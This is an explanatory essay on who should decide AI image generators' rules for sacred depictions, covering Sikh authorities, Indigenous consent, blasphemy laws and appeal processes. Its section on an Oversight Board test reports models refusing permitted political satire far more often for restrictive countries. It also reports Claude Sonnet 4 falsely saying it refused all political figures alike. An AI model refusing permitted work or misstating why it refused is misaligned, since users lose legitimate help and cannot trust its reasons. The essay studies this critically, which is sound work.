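The strongest reason to listen to the SGPC is its knowledge of the tradition and its more than twenty years of ruling on Guru images, which no AI company has. But its complaint, as Moudgil reported it, combined two different requests. An engineer who read about inaccurate information and distorted depictions could conclude that Sikhs wanted better pictures of the Gurus, whereas the SGPC's rule forbids animating them even accurately.

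Sikh organisations have since concentrated on scripture. In January 2026 United Sikhs (UK), a British charity, complained about an app called Sikh GPT that had invented verses, according to Asia Samachar's *‘Sikh GPT’ raises alarm after inaccuracies found in Gurbani content* (2026). This time the app's promoters replied, telling a journalist by email that it was in an early testing phase and that they welcomed correction (Asia Samachar's *Sikh GPT in early testing phase, says promoter* (2026)). A small firm that sells to Sikhs has much more reason to reply than a company with a billion users.

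After meeting the charity's representatives, the SGPC formed an eight-member sub-committee on AI. One of its members argues in The Tribune's *Task before Sikh Panth* that protest won't be enough and that Sikhs need to deal directly with OpenAI, Meta and Google. He proposes giving the companies authenticated scripture in a form their systems can use. This is a sensible remedy for invented verses, but a similar approach wouldn't work for pictures of the Gurus, because approved portraits would only help a model draw more convincing ones.

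Other complaints concern images that a filter looking only for Gurus would miss. In March 2026 Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, the acting head of the Akal Takht, responded to an AI image of a turbaned skeleton wearing shoes inside the Golden Temple complex. According to PTC News' *Sri Akal Takht Sahib acting Jathedar raises concern over misuse of AI* (2026), he told Sikhs to report such pictures to social media platforms instead of sharing them, and added that AI itself is not harmful.

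### Who speaks for the Sikhs?

Moudgil overstates the SGPC's mandate by describing it as representing Sikhs across the world. It is an Indian statutory body whose electorate lives in northern India, so a Sikh in Vancouver or Birmingham has no vote. Indian law has also denied the vote to Sehajdhari Sikhs, who follow the faith without keeping all its outward forms, such as unshorn hair. The SGPC's members therefore have a stronger claim to speak for many observant Sikhs in Punjab than for a young animator in Canada.

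Dissenters may also struggle to be heard. Asia Samachar's *Sikhi and AI* (2024), an opinion piece, alleges that scholars who challenge popular legends about the Gurus face abuse, threats of expulsion from the community and even violence. The writer takes a side in these disputes, and the piece is not a survey of Sikh opinion. Still, a company that consulted only the established authorities would probably not hear from such scholars.

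Even senior religious figures can take opposite sides. In November 2026, Giani Raghbir Singh, a former head of the Akal Takht, chaired a Punjab government committee meeting on a sacrilege law. A panel from the Akal Takht itself stayed away because the government had not suspended the existing Act, according to Hindustan Times' *Anti-sacrilege law* (2026). An AI company that asked for "the Sikh view" that week could have received conflicting answers from two groups with strong credentials.

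A company can still treat the SGPC's request as good evidence of what a large Sikh institution wants, publish it, and invite other Sikhs to respond before adopting a rule. The company should also say that it has followed the SGPC's request, which is more accurate than saying that it respects "Sikh beliefs".

### Indigenous consent and the CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have developed a more demanding standard than consultation, called free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the activity begins, and "informed" means that the people concerned understand what they are agreeing to. They must also be able to refuse. In the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, the standard applies to governments, for example when they want to approve projects on Indigenous land. A developer that adopted it voluntarily would ask for consent before training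 a model on restricted designs.

The CARE principles apply similar ideas to data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published them in 2019 partly in response to a movement for open data that had concentrated on making data easy to find and reuse. The letters stand for:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
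- **Authority to control:** they should govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should show how the use supports the people it came from.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should guide decisions throughout the data's life, including later uses.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put this approach into practice. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record phrases, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days, and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. It declined to sell them to an outside company and wrote a licence that makes it their guardian. The volunteers knew who would hold their recordings and why. A community that keeps an image secret could not ask the public for copies of it in the same way. Still, Te Hiku Media's work with speech shows that a small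 community can govern data for AI without rejecting the technology.

The standard would be unworkable if a company applied it to every picture with an Indigenous subject. The company would have to refuse an Aboriginal teacher's request for a picture of a family at the beach until it had negotiated with the right group. The standard works much better for sacred sites, secret designs and ceremonies, which are fewer and where a disclosure is hard to undo.

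Collective consent can also leave an individual without a say. An artist may want to use her family's designs in a generated film while senior people refuse, and outsiders are badly placed to judge between them. A company has good reason to defer on secret knowledge to the people the group's own law recognises, because the artist's right to see a design doesn't necessarily include a right to give it to a software company. That reason doesn't apply to her opinions about the group or to a picture of her own daily life.

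### States and blasphemy laws

A government can claim that a parliament passed its rules and that people can challenge them in court, neither of which is true of a company's filter. It can also arrest a company's local staff. But many of the laws that apply to sacred images are blasphemy laws, which the Pew Research Center counted in 79 countries and territories in 2019. Section 295-C of Pakistan's penal code allows the death penalty for defiling Muhammad's name, expressly including by "visible representation".

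The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, set out its position on such laws in *General Comment No. 34* (2011). The comment interprets the right to free expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries, including Pakistan, have ratified. The comment isn't binding in the way the treaty is, but courts and UN bodies treat it as authoritative.

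According to the Committee, bans on showing disrespect for a religion are incompatible with the Covenant unless they target advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Even then, the law must be necessary and proportionate. It may not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, and governments may not use it to punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine. A government that follows this position can ban a generated poster that urges people to attack a mosque, but not a reverent portrait of Muhammad or most mocking ones.

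The comment limits governments and doesn't oblige any company to draw anything. But when a government makes a demand, companies have their own responsibility under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Oversight Board explains that, under these principles, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local requirements conflict with those rights. For a generator, the least restrictive way to obey a country's blasphemy law is to refuse the picture only in that country. Refusing it worldwide to please one government would apply that country's blasphemy law to people its parliament has no power over.

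Religious authorities that ask the state for help may still object to the laws it passes. The SGPC appealed to India's home minister for a policy on AI content, and Gargaj asked both central and state governments for one. Yet in June 2026 he gave the Punjab government a month to amend its new law on sacrilege against the Sikh scripture. IANS's *Akal Takht asks Punjab govt to remove objectionable clauses from Sacrilege Law* (2026) reported that he objected to legislators defining religious terms, including the word for a volume of the scripture, and to the lack of consultation. A company that adopts a government's definition of religious insult may therefore be following one that the religion's leaders reject.

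### Ten models and political criticism

A state's restrictions can also spread without a formal demand. In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten language models from six developers. It chose five jurisdictions that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction, it named four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole, and asked five times for a protest flyer and a satirical poem about each one. The requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

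On average the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% about the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models. The Board's text gives separate figures for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
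| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The two Gemini models share a developer but behaved very differently, so a company's general policy can't be the whole explanation. The law can't be either, because Taiwan, which protects political speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. The gap also disappeared for other kinds of request. The models refused 41% of requests for opinions about leaders and governments in both groups of jurisdictions.

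The Board could not establish what caused the gap. Models may have absorbed caution from their training data, learned it in safety training, or followed deliberate restrictions. The ten jurisdictions also differ in many ways besides their speech laws, and every request was in English. The Board tested text, not images, and none of its requests concerned religious taboos. The study is evidence that a refusal in one country can match another country's restrictions, but it gives only a reason to suspect that the same happens with sacred pictures. A similar experiment could ask image generators for pictures of Muhammad, Jesus and the Buddha from a country with no blasphemy law, and vary whether the request mentions a country that has one.

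The models' explanations were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey and said it wouldn't do so for any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. A user who saw only the refusal would have wrongly believed that the model treated all political figures alike.

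### Users and public consultations

Users have a good claim to decide what they see, and a setting lets them do so without persuading anyone else. They have a weaker claim to decide whether or how a generator depicts a stranger's dead mother. Someone also has to choose the default for users who never change it, and some developers have asked the public to help.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Unlike most consultations, the exercise measurably changed a model's behaviour. A model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and did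 about as well at language and mathematics.

OpenAI has run similar exercises on a comparable scale. Maginative mentions a pilot with more than 1,000 users. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a larger effort in which people from several countries compared possible answers. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI revised some passages where they didn't.

General consultations suit broad principles much better than the norms of small communities. Perhaps half a million Sikhs live in the United States, so a representative sample of 1,000 Americans would include one or two of them and almost certainly no Anangu. The American exercise also kept principles that won support across its main groups of voters and dropped the divisive ones. That is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it would leave out questions like whether anyone may draw Muhammad.

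A developer could instead divide the decisions between two groups. A broad public could decide whether families should be able to pause the generation of images of a dead relative at all, and how much proof a company may ask of them. People from communities with mourning restrictions could then decide what the pause should cover. The developer would have to recruit this second group deliberately.

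### Opt-in and opt-out

Whoever sets the default must also decide who has to act to change it. Under an opt-out rule, the generator draws a subject until someone entitled to object does, while an opt-in rule requires consent from someone entitled to give it before the generator draws the subject.

Most people keep the default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein compared European systems of organ donation. The effective consent rate was 99.98% in Austria, where people counted as donors unless they objected, and 12% in Germany, where they had to sign up. Differences in Austrian and German views on donation are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

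The effect would probably be stronger for depiction taboos because fewer people know that there is anything to sign. Suppose 100 families each lose a well-known relative, and 60 of the families want no new pictures of the relative for a while, while 40 don't mind. In both groups, one family in five hears about the company's procedure and uses it if needed, so the default decides the outcome for the other 80 families. Under opt-out, 12 of the 60 families object in time, and the generator goes on drawing the relatives of the other 48 against their wishes. Under opt-in, 8 of the 40 give permission, and the generator refuses pictures that the other 32 would have accepted.

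| | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the work | The family or community, which must find each company and prove its authority | The company or user who wants the picture |
| Who is missed | People who don't know the product exists, are in mourning or distrust the company | People who would welcome the picture but belong to a group with nobody authorised to consent |
| Who gains from silence | The company and its users | Those who object |
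| A real case | OpenAI's list for public figures | Ara Irititja, which reopens material only after the family agrees |

Opt-in produces fewer errors with the invented numbers, but that alone doesn't make it better. If 90 of the 100 families were instead happy to see new portraits, opt-in would wrongly refuse pictures of 72 relatives, while opt-out would wrongly draw 8. The company also has to weigh the distress caused by wrongly drawing a portrait against what is lost by wrongly refusing one, including satire of dead dictators.

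Opt-in is clearly right for secret designs and restricted sites, where a mistake is permanent. Opt-out is adequate for living politicians and film stars, who have staff to submit the request. For the recently dead, a company could keep opt-out but do most of the work itself, for example by checking public notices from families and Indigenous broadcasters.

Neither procedure works for depictions of Muhammad, because no person or council can consent or object on behalf of all Muslims. If one authority's objection were enough, the strictest body that objected would set the rule for everyone. The company has to set the default itself and defend its decision.

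### What a contestable default needs

If no claimant has the authority to settle these questions alone, people need a way to challenge whoever settles them. That requires at least a published rule, a truthful reason for each refusal, an appeal process and a date for reviewing the default.

A published rule lets people see what they are objecting to. Meta kept its exception for Indigenous dress in confidential guidelines, so it was of little use to people who couldn't cite it. A vague rule such as "We protect religious figures" would be only slightly better. A useful rule would state whether it covers Jesus as well as Muhammad, still portraits as well as animation, and private use as well as publication, and would name any authority or government that had asked for it. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage, including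 training, and set out in advance how they will treat demands that conflict with human rights.

The company has to leave some details out of the published text. A list of recently dead people would break the restriction it was meant to enforce, and a precise description of a secret design would reveal it. The company can publish the category, the procedure and the number of requests it has accepted, and let the affected community check the entries.

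The Board's results suggest that a developer who wants to give users truthful reasons for refusals shouldn't let the model explain them. Instead, the filter that blocks a request should return a code, and the user should see a sentence that a member of staff has written and checked for that code. For a rule based on the SGPC's request, the sentence might be: "We do not animate the Sikh Gurus. We adopted this rule after a request from the SGPC, and some Sikhs disagree with it." If the model declined and no rule was involved, the message should state that. Since 2024, Meta has told users when it removes their posts because of a government request, so a large company can do this at scale.

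Appeals have to be open to people who never used the product. A user whose request is refused can complain through the app, but a mourner who finds a picture on another website may not know which company's model made it. The company therefore needs a public form, available in the complainant's language, that accepts the picture, and staff who can check whether its system produced it. Someone other than the team that wrote the rule should decide the appeal. The Oversight Board, funded by a trust separate from Meta, decides appeals for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but its decisions don't bind the makers of image generators.

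Some appeals need faster answers than others. An answer after six months is tolerable in a dispute about Ottoman miniatures but useless to a family whose mourning lasts four months. It would also help complainants if several companies shared an appeals office. The SGPC would then have had to write one letter instead of fifteen.

A review date keeps a judgement from becoming permanent by neglect. For a mourning restriction, the company should agree with the family either on when to ask again or to wait until the family contacts it. A rule about the Gurus might come up for review each year and whenever the SGPC or Akal Takht issues a new decision, because their position has changed several times since 2003. A block imposed because of a threat of violence should lapse within weeks unless someone can show that the threat continues. The company should never consider relaxing the universal limit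 on sexual images of children, but it should still check how well its filters enforce it.

Developers should also repeat the tests whenever they replace a model, because the new one may apply the same written rule differently, as the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro suggests. If developers published how often each version refuses permitted pictures and how often it draws forbidden ones, a Shia artist and a Sikh committee could argue from the same figures.
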